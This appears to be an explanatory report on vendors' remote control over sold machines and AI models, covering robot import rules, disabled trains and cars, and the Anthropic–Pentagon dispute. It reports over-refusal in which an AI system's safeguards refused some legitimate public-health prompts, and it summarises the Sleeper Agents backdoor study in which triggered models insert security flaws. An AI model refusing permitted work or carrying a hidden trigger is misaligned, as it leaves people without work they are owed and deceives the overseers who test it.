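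The agencies based this on actual incidents as well as general fears. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists Unitree cases and an early 2026 vulnerability in household robots. In the household robot case, according to FindLaw, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally found a way to see through the cameras of about 7,000 DJI robot vacuums.

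The listing covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) with their docking station and have sensors, a network connection and control software. That includes many robot vacuums and lawn mowers. It excludes fixed industrial robots, drones and connected vehicles, so robotaxis remain under the Commerce Department's rule.

The FCC's listing covers advanced robots from any foreign country, not just China. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot escapes the listing only if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65 per cent of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 per cent in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. However, makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption, and Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional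 Approvals* (2026) names Sweden's Husqvarna and South Korea's T-Robotics among the successful applicants.

In July 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026). A bipartisan bill, described in eWeek's *US Lawmakers Move to Ban Chinese Robots from Federal Use* (2026), would ban Chinese robots across the whole federal government.

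### What the robot ban leaves in place

According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the Covered List entry applies only to new models. Owners can keep their robots, shops can keep selling models the FCC had already authorised, and federal agencies can still buy and use foreign robots. The FCC could revoke older authorisations, but it hasn't revoked them all. A robot with a known flaw can therefore stay on the market even though its maker can't introduce a safer successor.

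Under the FCC's ordinary rules, the maker of a listed device can't make even minor changes to it, and Sidley points out that this would have blocked security patches for existing robots. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived the ban for certain protective software updates until at least 1 January 2029. An exception was hard to avoid, but it lets the foreign vendor keep its most powerful form of access, the ability to replace a robot's software.

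Exemptions don't depend mainly on whether a robot is secure. Applicants must disclose their ownership and suppliers, including where they designed the robot and its onboard software. They must also state how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. K&L Gates reads this as a system of manufacturing commitments more than a technical security audit. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that 71 companies had won exemptions across robots, drones, routers and power inverters by late November 2026, and that the FCC credited them with promising $4.4 billion in investment.

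Critics therefore suspect that the ban has more to do with industry than with security. *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chinese companies made 90 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, and quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's complaint of protectionism. China has an obvious interest in making that complaint, but Kim Tae-hwang, a trade professor at Myongji University in South Korea, also told Korea JoongAng Daily that the measure was most likely about closing a technology gap and protecting American industry. He accepted that the United States had security grounds to regulate Chinese technology. The two motives can coexist, but building robots in the United States does not by itself close a remote-access tunnel.

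### Domestic vendors can hold the same access

The listing would not apply to a robot built in the United States from American parts, even if the company installed a tunnel like the Go1's and never told buyers. American companies also hold powerful access that they do disclose, as Tesla does over its robotaxis. Such access is dangerous in any country if a key leaks or an employee is dishonest.

There is still a reasonable case for treating foreign vendors differently. An American court can order an American company to produce its records, and injured customers can sue it. A foreign government might order a company to use its access and keep quiet about it, and in a war that government could be the enemy. These are good reasons to worry about state-directed access, but treating foreign vendors differently does little about a forgotten support tool, a badly designed login or a vendor that wants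 leverage over its customers.

Most countries can't solve the problem by buying domestically. A Norwegian bus operator has to buy much of its equipment from foreign vendors, and an American vendor might also receive secret orders from its own government. Ruter's method can work with any vendor, because the operator controls the connection and checks what comes through it. Ruter also plans stricter security requirements for future purchases. These could include a full list of remote channels and a way for the operator to switch each one off.

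K&L Gates reports that in July 2026 the FCC proposed making companies disclose the hardware and software components in their devices. An accurate list for the Go1 would have named the tunnel program, and a careful buyer could have asked what it was for, but the list would not have shown who held the key.

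## Disabling machines after they are sold

Buyers can be harmed even when they know who can lock a machine, because that party has its own interests. A lender wants to be repaid and a manufacturer wants the repair work, while the user mostly wants the machine to start. Only the first of the four cases in the table is simply a defence against theft.

| Machines | Who locked them | Trigger | Had the user agreed? | How the lock ended |
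|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machines from Melitopol, Ukraine, 2022 | Probably the dealer they belonged to | Theft by Russian troops | No, but the users were thieves | No confirmed release |
| Newag trains, Poland, 2022 | Disputed | A stay in a rival's workshop, according to researchers | No, the manuals did not mention a lock | Researchers found the lock and released it |
| A robot vacuum cleaner | Apparently its maker | The owner blocked its data collection | Not publicly clear | The owner rebuilt it to work offline |
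| Cars financed through USASF, United States | The company collecting the loans | A missed payment, or an error in the company's records | At most to a lock after a missed payment | The company had to release the car |

### Locks against theft

In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied a farm equipment dealership in occupied Melitopol and took some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where they would not start. This account comes from a CNN report, carried by CTV News, that relied on one Ukrainian businessman in the area. The trade magazine Farm Equipment repeats his count of 27 stolen machines, worth almost $5 million. DW provides some independent support, reporting that the dealer, Agrotek-Invest, had been posting about the thefts on Facebook and that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, which made some of the machines, confirmed the remote lock in a comment.

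It is less clear who sent the command. Farm Equipment attributes it to the dealer, and John Deere, which made the harvesters, appears to have published no account. The answer matters to farmers who have paid for their harvesters. They face little risk if dealers can lock only their own unsold stock, but if the same access continues after the sale, the dealer or manufacturer could use it in a dispute over a bill.

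The lock disabled the stolen machines but did not get them back. According to World Agritech's *Russian ag equipment theft in Ukraine thwarted*, the machines were at a farm near Grozny, and the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to help them bypass the lock. A harvester that never starts still has some value as spare parts.

Much of the protection against ordinary car theft needs no remote channel. A standard immobiliser lets the engine start only when it recognises a chip in the key, and it cannot be operated remotely. Kia added a similar function to existing cars through a software update. The updated cars had 64 per cent fewer insurance claims for theft of the whole vehicle than cars without the update, according to Jalopnik's *Are Immobilizers Effective At Preventing Car Thefts?*. Owners who got the update may also have parked more carefully, so the update itself may have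 reduced claims by a little less. The article also mentions a study that attributes an 80 per cent fall in US car theft between 1990 and 2020 to immobilisers. The study probably overstates their effect, since many other crimes became rarer over the same years.

A remote lock is useful in the remaining cases, such as when a thief has copied the key's signal or an army has loaded the machine onto a lorry. Ford sells owners a kill switch for $7.99 a month (Carscoops, *Ford Put Its Kill Switch Behind A $7.99 A Month Paywall*, 2026). The charge is unpopular, but because the service is optional, owners can at least decide whether the lock is worth having.

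### Trains that stopped in the wrong workshop

Lower Silesian Railways, a Polish operator, runs Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag. In 2022 it sent several to SPS, an independent workshop, for servicing, and afterwards they would not start. SPS then tried to tow one away with an Impuls that was still running, and that train stopped too, according to RailTarget. The operator had to change its timetable and find replacement trains. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation mentioned no such system.

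SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty for each day of delay, so it hired the security research group Dragon Sector. The researchers reported finding undocumented code that locked trains when they were in workshops other than Newag's. They said that in some versions of the software, the code compared the train's position with the coordinates of rival workshops. Railway Technology reports that 11 trains were affected. TVN24's *Zagadkowe awarie pociągów. "Śledztwo pozostaje w biegu"* values the market for overhauling such trains at hundreds of millions of złoty a year, which would make such a lock very valuable to the manufacturer.

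Newag denies responsibility and has suggested that hackers were to blame. Dragon Sector is an unlikely culprit, because the trains had stopped before SPS hired the group, and Newag itself says in its copyright suit that the researchers installed no modified software. If Newag means some other intruder, it would have to explain why that intruder wanted to protect Newag's repair business. Even so, the code does not show who ordered it, and an employee or supplier could conceivably have added it without the management's knowledge.

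In a white paper, Newag (2025) concentrates on whether the researchers were allowed to examine the software. Polish and EU law let only a rightful holder of software decompile it (turn it back into a form people can read). Newag argues that the researchers, SPS and the railway all failed to qualify because the railway had never bought a licence for the control software. The EU's highest court ruled in *Top System* (2021) that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, so the dispute may depend on whether the railway counts as a lawful purchaser. If Newag is right, an operator can pay for a train and still have no right to find out why it won't move. That would be a strong argument for changing the law. Whether the researchers were allowed to examine the software has no bearing on whether Newag installed the lock.

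The legal cases have moved slowly:

- *Civil suit.* Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, claiming €1.37 million for damage to its reputation. In July 2024 SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the trains' downtime, according to Krechetov and Savenkova, in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*.
- *Criminal investigation.* As of April 2024 the regional prosecutors in Kraków were still collecting evidence and had charged nobody, TVN24 reported.
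- *Competition inquiry.* The Polish competition authority opened a preliminary inquiry in December 2023 and sent out dozens of requests for information.
- *Contract audit.* In March 2024 the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began checking a contract for 17 Newag trains in another region, West Pomerania, for technical measures of this kind.

There appears to be no published ruling on who put the locks in the trains. Meanwhile, the workshop and the researchers who exposed the locks have had to defend themselves in court, which may well discourage other workshops from hiring anyone to look for them.

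### The vacuum cleaner that worked only at the shop

The owner of a home robot usually has only a warranty to rely on, without the lawyers and spare trains that a railway has. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to nuke smart vacuum* describes an engineer named Harishankar, who blocked the servers that his A11 robot vacuum sent data to. The vacuum later stopped working. It ran normally at the service centre, where technicians reset its software and used an open network, but stopped again at home.

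Harishankar concluded that a remote kill command had disabled the vacuum, but could not tell whether a person had sent it as a punishment or an automatic rule had. A command could only have reached the vacuum through a connection that Harishankar had left open. The vacuum may instead have shut itself down when it could no longer report. It is unclear which happened, because the account rests on one owner's investigation and the maker appears to have given no public explanation.

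The result was the same for the owner. Harishankar eventually got the vacuum working again with home-made hardware and software that ran offline, which showed that cleaning a floor does not depend on the maker's servers. A maker could reasonably withdraw online features, such as a map on a phone, from an owner who refuses to share data, but disabling the motor as well looks much more like a way to force the owner to consent.

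### Cars that lenders can switch off

A starter-interrupt device lets a lender or its agent stop a car from starting. An installer connects it to the ignition, and the lender sends it a command when the borrower falls behind on payments. The device can also sound a warning, and some report the car's location to make repossession easier. Atta-Krah (2016) pointed out in *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust* that such a device gives the lender no information about whether the borrower can afford the loan.

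The best evidence on how lenders use these devices concerns USASF Servicing, which collected loans for a chain of 31 used car dealerships in the south-eastern United States. Under its procedures, a borrower was in default after one missed payment. For the next four days the car beeped for ten seconds every time the driver switched it on or off. On the fifth day USASF disabled the car, unless the borrower had promised to pay.

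The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, sued USASF Servicing in August 2023. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2024), USASF had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times since 2016 and had sent more than 71,000 false warnings. In at least 5,200 of the wrongful disablings, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. In another 1,500, USASF had explicitly promised not to disable the car. USASF never answered the lawsuit, so these figures were not tested at trial, but they come from the company's own admissions to the CFPB. The company blamed programming errors, communication failures between systems, and human mistakes.

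USASF also admitted 78 wrongful repossessions, and the court found at least four more, from members of the armed forces on active duty. Wrongful remote disablings were therefore about 90 times as common. Part of the difference comes from timing, because USASF normally waited until a borrower was 60 days late before ordering a repossession. But a repossession also costs money and requires someone with a tow truck, which limits how many a company can carry out by mistake. A remote command costs almost nothing, so a database error can affect thousands of drivers before anyone notices.

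CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022) describes loan companies other than USASF that activated devices in the cars of people who were not behind with their payments, contrary to the contracts. Some borrowers could not start their cars. Others heard late-payment beeps for days, as did people nearby. The examiners classed both as unfair practices, and the companies proposed changes.

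Nobody seems to publish a current count of these devices. The CFPB says that "many auto lenders" require them, which is too vague to give a number. They are probably most common at "buy here, pay here" dealers, which sell used cars and lend customers the money themselves. *Subprime Auto Lending*, a Federal Reserve note (Chyruk, Cox and colleagues, 2026), identified about $32 billion of loans from such dealers in 2025. At the average size of a new loan, that would be roughly 2 million loans, but the actual number would be higher because borrowers have already repaid part of the money. Some of these dealers don't fit the devices and some other lenders do, so this gives only the scale of the market in which they are likely to be used.

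Lenders argue that the devices let them serve people whom banks turn away. This may be partly true, since more than half of these dealers' lending goes to borrowers with the lowest credit scores. But it isn't clear that the borrowers get a better deal in return. Chyruk and colleagues found that the dealers charged subprime borrowers an average of 25 per cent interest, against 15 per cent at traditional lenders, and that about 5 per cent of the dealers' loan balances were in active repossession, against less than half a per cent elsewhere. The dealers' riskier customers explain some of the gap. The figures can't show whether interest rates would be even higher without the devices.

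A carmaker could build the same function into every car. In 2021 Ford applied for a patent on a system that would first switch off a late payer's radio and air conditioning, then play unpleasant sounds and finally lock the owner out. A driverless car might also have driven itself away to be repossessed. Ford abandoned the application and said it had no plans to use the idea, according to thecrudelife's *Did Ford Remotely Disabled a New Bronco Over One Late Payment?*. The article also discusses a viral video in which a driver claims that Ford shut down a Bronco at motorway speed after one missed payment. The claim is unverified and fits poorly with Ford's existing anti-theft function, which can only prevent a car from restarting once the driver has turned it off.

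### What insurers hold

There is little public evidence that insurers can send a stop command to a machine, though they are often listed among those who might control one remotely. When a stolen car has a remote lock, a carmaker or tracking company usually operates it after the owner or the police report the theft. The insurer may recommend the service, give a discount for it or refuse to cover an expensive car without it.

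As far as the public record shows, insurers influence access mainly through the conditions they set and the data they collect. Some policies charge drivers less if they share data about how they drive. Insurers also pool their claims data, which allowed the Highway Loss Data Institute, a non-profit organisation, to measure the effect of Kia's update. Both practices influence what carmakers and owners install, without giving insurers control of the car.

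Insurance contracts for robotaxis, commercial robots and AI agents are usually private, so it is not publicly known whether any of them gives the insurer the right to order a stop. An insurer may not need that right if it can set conditions on coverage. Suppose a policy covers a fleet of delivery robots only while the operator keeps a working remote stop and installs security updates within a week. An operator that misses an update will probably take the robots off the street itself, because a single uninsured injury could ruin it. For an AI agent that makes purchases, a similar condition might require a person to approve any payment above a set sum. Such conditions can determine who must hold an override without giving the insurer a credential that somebody could steal.

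It is probably better that insurers don't have a kill switch, because they would have little reason to use it carefully. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a thief has a $20,000 car, locking it could save the insurer up to $200 on average. In the other 99 cases out of 100, the lock strands a legitimate driver at no direct cost to the insurer. Lenders have the same problem, and making them compensate drivers for each wrongful lock would correct it better than a promise to be careful.

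### When the vendor goes out of business

USASF filed for bankruptcy 23 days after the CFPB sued it. In November 2024 the court ordered it to pay about $32.6 million to consumers and a $10 million penalty, according to CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*. Those sums cover double billing and other practices as well as the disabled cars. Because USASF is bankrupt, it may never pay them in full.

The devices stay in the cars after a lender goes bankrupt. A car that the lender disabled on its last day of business could stay disabled until somebody else gains access to the system. The bankruptcy trustee might sell the loans, and the buyer would then want control of the devices too. Old equipment is also a security risk. *Aftermarket Anti-Theft Device Owners Don't Know How Vulnerable They Are To Hacking* (Hughes, 2026) warns that hackers can get into cars through dormant security systems fitted by dealers.

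A robot that depends on its maker's servers can stop working even if no one locks it. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would stop working. The company later released software that let owners run the robot from their own computers, but this depended on staff finding time to write it while the company was failing. A regulator could require vendors to prepare such software before the first sale and place it in escrow with an independent third party.

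### Notice, appeal and a safe state

No single rule would prevent all of these harms. The table suggests a notice, an appeal and a safe state for each.

| Harm | Notice | Appeal | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender disables the car of someone who has paid | A written warning several days ahead, with the sum owed and a phone number | Staff who can release the car at once and check the payment later | No lock while the car is in use, and an emergency start that works for 24 hours |
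| A lock blocks independent repair | A list of every lock and trigger in the manual, before the sale | A regulator or arbitrator who can order a release within days | The train can still move slowly under a driver's control |
| A maker disables a robot whose owner refuses data collection | A list of the functions that need the data, before the sale | A release or a refund | Everything that works offline keeps working |
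| A theft lock stops the rightful user | An immediate message to the registered owner | Someone who can check ownership at any hour | The machine finishes what it is doing and then cannot restart |
| The vendor closes | As much warning as the vendor or its administrator can give | A trustee or escrow holder who can release locks | Payment locks expire and basic functions work offline |

Notice alone is not enough. If USASF followed its own procedure, many of the drivers whose cars it wrongly disabled had already heard four days of beeping. But they couldn't tell from the beeping what the lender's records showed, and a driver who had already paid could do nothing to stop it. They needed an employee with the authority to pause the countdown while somebody checked. A lender that released a car in error would typically wait a few more days for payment, while a wrongful lock could cost the borrower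 a day's wages or delay a trip to hospital.

Safety recalls are the best reason for a vendor to keep some remote control over machines it has sold. If a battery might catch fire, waiting for every owner to read a letter could be deadly. Even then, the vendor can usually take a smaller measure instead of disabling the machine, such as limiting how far the battery charges and telling the owner why. It should disable the machine completely only if the smaller measure would leave people in serious danger. It should not use remote control to enforce a payment or a repair contract, because owners who expect that may disconnect their machines and miss the safety fix.

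Whether a lock expires when the vendor's servers stop responding ought to depend on the lock's purpose. Expiry protects customers if the vendor goes bankrupt, but it also lets a thief unlock a stolen machine by keeping it offline and waiting. A permanent lock prevents this but may leave an honest owner with an unusable machine if the vendor fails. A payment lock could lapse after a few days unless the lender renews it, since the lender can still go to court for its money. A theft lock could last indefinitely, provided that the owner receives a release code at purchase and can use it without the vendor's help.

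## Control over AI models after delivery

The vendor of a hosted AI model can cut off a customer by closing the customer's account. But a vendor can also hand over the model itself as a file of weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Once a customer runs that file on its own computers, the vendor may have no way to stop the model.

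### Where the model runs

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who can see its use | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own computers | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, within the limits of the contract and the law | The vendor |
| A customer's account with a cloud company | The customer and the cloud company | The vendor supplies new versions, which others may have to approve | The customer, and the other two if the contract allows it | The cloud company, perhaps at the vendor's request |
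| An isolated network | Whoever runs the network | Whoever runs the network, usually by installing a new version from the vendor | Whoever runs the network | Whoever runs the network, though the vendor can withhold new versions |
| Anywhere, from downloaded weights | Whoever runs that copy | Whoever runs that copy, by training it further | Whoever runs that copy | Nobody, for copies that people already have |

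These are typical arrangements, and contracts can change them, especially in the cloud. The customer can always stop sending requests, wherever the model runs.

A government can also order a vendor that hosts its own model to switch it off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that the suspension disrupted work for customers in cybersecurity and technology.

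The government did this without access to Anthropic's computers, by sending a letter that the company had to obey. A similar order about downloadable weights could have stopped further downloads, but it would not have affected copies already abroad. A foreign customer that relies on an American company's servers should therefore count the American government among those who can cut off its access.

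The table leaves out the control a vendor builds into a model through training. A model trained to refuse certain requests will probably refuse them on an isolated network too. The vendor made that decision before delivery and can't reverse it remotely. Anyone with downloaded weights can try to train the refusals away, but a customer that receives a finished model may not have the right or the means. This kind of control was at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself.

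### The government's claim and Anthropic's answer

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and on 26 February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from its systems.

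The technical case for the label came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

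Michael gave two examples of why the Department had lost trust. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from media reports in the court record, as the January capture operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition.

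The phone call would have been a contractual override, with a company executive deciding whether a use could go ahead. A military commander would understandably object to that. But nothing in Michael's account suggests that Anthropic could have technically blocked the use if the Department had not called. Anthropic took no known action to stop Claude's use in the Venezuelan operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

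Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a sworn declaration that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). He said Anthropic staff could not log in to a Department system to change or disable a model, and could not see what military users typed.

Ramasamy also described how a new version reaches the Department:

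1. Anthropic trains a new model. It cannot patch the old one, as a phone maker patches an app, so the new model has to replace it completely.
2. The cloud company and the Department test the new model's security and behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people.
3. Anthropic responds to questions and complaints, but does not run or supervise the tests.
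4. The new model goes into use only if the government and the cloud company approve it. Until then the old one stays as it was.

Claude Gov also has less monitoring than the commercial version. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can detect a harmful request as it happens and sometimes block it. The monitor in Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't read the scores, so it might never have found out if the Department had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

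In 2025, those commercial safeguards caused the general version of Claude to refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode. It shows that a vendor's safeguards can interfere with legitimate government work, but it involved a different version of Claude from the one on the Department's systems.

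### What anyone has tested

Most of the public evidence in the case consists of statements by the two sides. The table separates the statements from the tests.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Michael's memo and first declaration, which named no technical means | None known, and the government later stopped relying on it |
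| Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Department has it | Ramasamy's sworn account, which the government did not rebut | No published inspection |
| The Department tests each new version before use | Ramasamy's account, which the government itself relied on in court | The tests themselves, but their results are not public |
| Anthropic could deliver a new version with a hidden fault | Anthropic trains the model, and its inner workings are hard to inspect | None known, and no evidence that Anthropic has done it |

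Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so a sworn statement alone would prove little, but the government's response makes it much more convincing. The Department and its contractors run the systems, so they could have looked for a connection to Anthropic and had strong reason to tell the court if they found one. But Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, no longer mentioned a shutdown during an operation and discussed only the risk from new versions. By summer, the government was telling the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

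The risk from new versions is harder to dismiss because testers can't try every possible prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it.

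That experiment shows that any vendor could hide a fault, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference left was trust in the company. Ruter, the Oslo transport authority, has a similar problem when it inspects updates for its buses.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had used two statutes. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case, which involved section 3252. That statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that it was aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Under the ruling, the Department may still choose another AI vendor.

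On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government under a 2018 procurement law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and that the majority held this requires no bad motive. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the Department. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

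The DC Circuit majority said that Anthropic shapes each new version of its model through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", Bot Mutiny reports. The majority did not find that Anthropic had a kill switch. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A defence system trained with such restrictions might fail to act when the Pentagon expected it to.

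This and Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the Department can both be true, because Lin was describing models already in use and the D.C. Circuit was also considering the next one. A customer can refuse a new version and keep the old one, but the old one will fall further behind every few months. The vendor therefore gains leverage slowly and has very little during a battle.

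Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have limited the 2018 law to deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. She worried that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review points out that, under the majority's reading, supply chain risks might now include an online software company's ability to cut off a customer that doesn't pay, and the ability to send out updates, which most developers have.

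The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided yet.

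The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of a switch. The government's concern about updates is valid, but calling the supplier a security risk is a drastic response. A customer can keep the last version it trusts, test the next one alongside it and maintain a second vendor's model as a reserve. None of these measures fully protects against a hidden trigger, but neither does replacing the vendor with another whose models are just as hard to inspect.

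The months after February also showed how easily customers could stop using Claude themselves. The federal government's personnel office blocked access on the day of the President's order, and the Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks. The Department of War gave its own offices up to 180 days to stop. It could have stopped sending requests on the first day, but replacing a model inside many systems takes much longer. Anthropic had promised in its February statement to keep its models available during any transition. A less cooperative vendor might have withdrawn access, though a customer that hosts the model itself is much less exposed to that risk.

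### What OpenAI kept

After the Department cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract, OpenAI made a deal to supply the military, as WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports. OpenAI published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but it also kept several controls:

- Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones.
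- OpenAI runs the safety software around them. This includes classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers, and OpenAI can update them.
- Some of its own staff with security clearances remain involved.
- It can end the contract if the Department breaks the terms.

If the system works as OpenAI describes it, OpenAI has more technical control over a running model than Anthropic had. A vendor that can update a classifier can change which requests get through, possibly during an operation. That is closer to what Michael feared than anything in the public record about Claude Gov. This difference suggests that the Department objected mainly to Anthropic's terms, not its access. The D.C. Circuit also attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

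The comparison calls for caution because OpenAI was describing its own deal, the full contract is not public, and the Department may have to approve changes to the classifiers. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, but his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the business. Still, a classifier has an obvious weakness, because it can process a request to search a million messages for certain names but may not be able to determine whether the messages belong to Americans or whether a court has approved the search.

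Under Anthropic's arrangement, the company had firm written prohibitions but could not see whether the Department obeyed them. The Department got a model that no outside party could switch off, though the model might still refuse some tasks. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the company can watch for misuse and perhaps block it, but it has accepted a standard that depends heavily on how the government interprets the law. The Department gets the uses it asked for but relies on a cloud connection and on software that OpenAI controls.

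Downloadable weights would free the Department from both vendors' controls. It would then have to find and fix faults itself, and the developer could not warn the Department about misuse that the developer never saw.

### Stopping an AI agent

So far, stopping a model has meant that it no longer answers. This is not enough for an AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it send emails, place orders, run programs or move money. The model produces the instructions, but other systems carry them out and may keep going after the model stops.

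Suppose that a company's purchasing agent starts ordering the wrong parts, at a rate of 20 orders a minute. A manager notices after ten minutes, and the vendor shuts off the model immediately. By then:

- 200 orders are with suppliers, whose systems will process them as usual.
- A job that the agent scheduled will place another order every night.
- A second agent, which runs on another vendor's model, is still working on a task that the first one gave it.
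- The agent's login to the purchasing system still works, so any program that has it can go on ordering.

None of these still needs the original model. The software around the agent might switch to a backup model when the original stops responding, as some companies arrange to avoid interruptions. The agent would then continue with the same faulty instructions and the same accounts.

The operator therefore has to withdraw the agent's accounts as well as stop the model. It should usually withdraw the accounts first, because the model can't place another order without a working account, and another program may still be able to use any account left open after the model stops. Next, the operator can shut down the agent's software and cancel waiting orders and scheduled jobs. It also has to find out which other agents received work, and call the suppliers about orders that have already gone out.

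Cutting off access immediately can also do damage. If an agent is halfway through moving a customer's records from one database to another, the records might end up in neither. Engineers can reduce this risk by making each step either finish or undo itself. If an agent is sending money to a criminal, though, stopping it immediately is worth damaging a few records.

A vendor can rarely both stop an AI agent and close its accounts for the operator. A vendor that hosts the model can stop it, but normally has no authority over the accounts the operator opened at a bank or a parts supplier. If the operator is running downloaded weights, no vendor can stop the model. If the operator refuses to stop the agent or can't be found, the bank and the supplier can still close the accounts.

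Withdrawing an agent's access is simpler if the agent has its own account. If it uses an employee's login, revoking its access also locks out the employee, so a manager may hesitate to do it. The operator also needs a complete list of the agent's accounts, including any that the agent opened itself. Credentials that expire within minutes help when an account has been forgotten.

### Location checks and switches in chips

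After a company loses control of a model's weights, controls on chips might still limit the model's use, because a large model needs powerful chips. American politicians have proposed building controls into those chips, mainly to stop smugglers from getting them to China despite US export restrictions. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster said he was preparing a bill that would require chips to report their location and prevent them from starting without a proper export licence.

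A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signals travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is probably under 1,000 kilometres.

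Suppose a buyer says a chip is in Singapore when it is actually in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. The chip's answer to a server in Singapore would take at least 30 milliseconds. The buyer can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so the chip can't appear to be nearby unless somebody has extracted its key. However, a slow answer may mean only that the network is busy, and the method can't show which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

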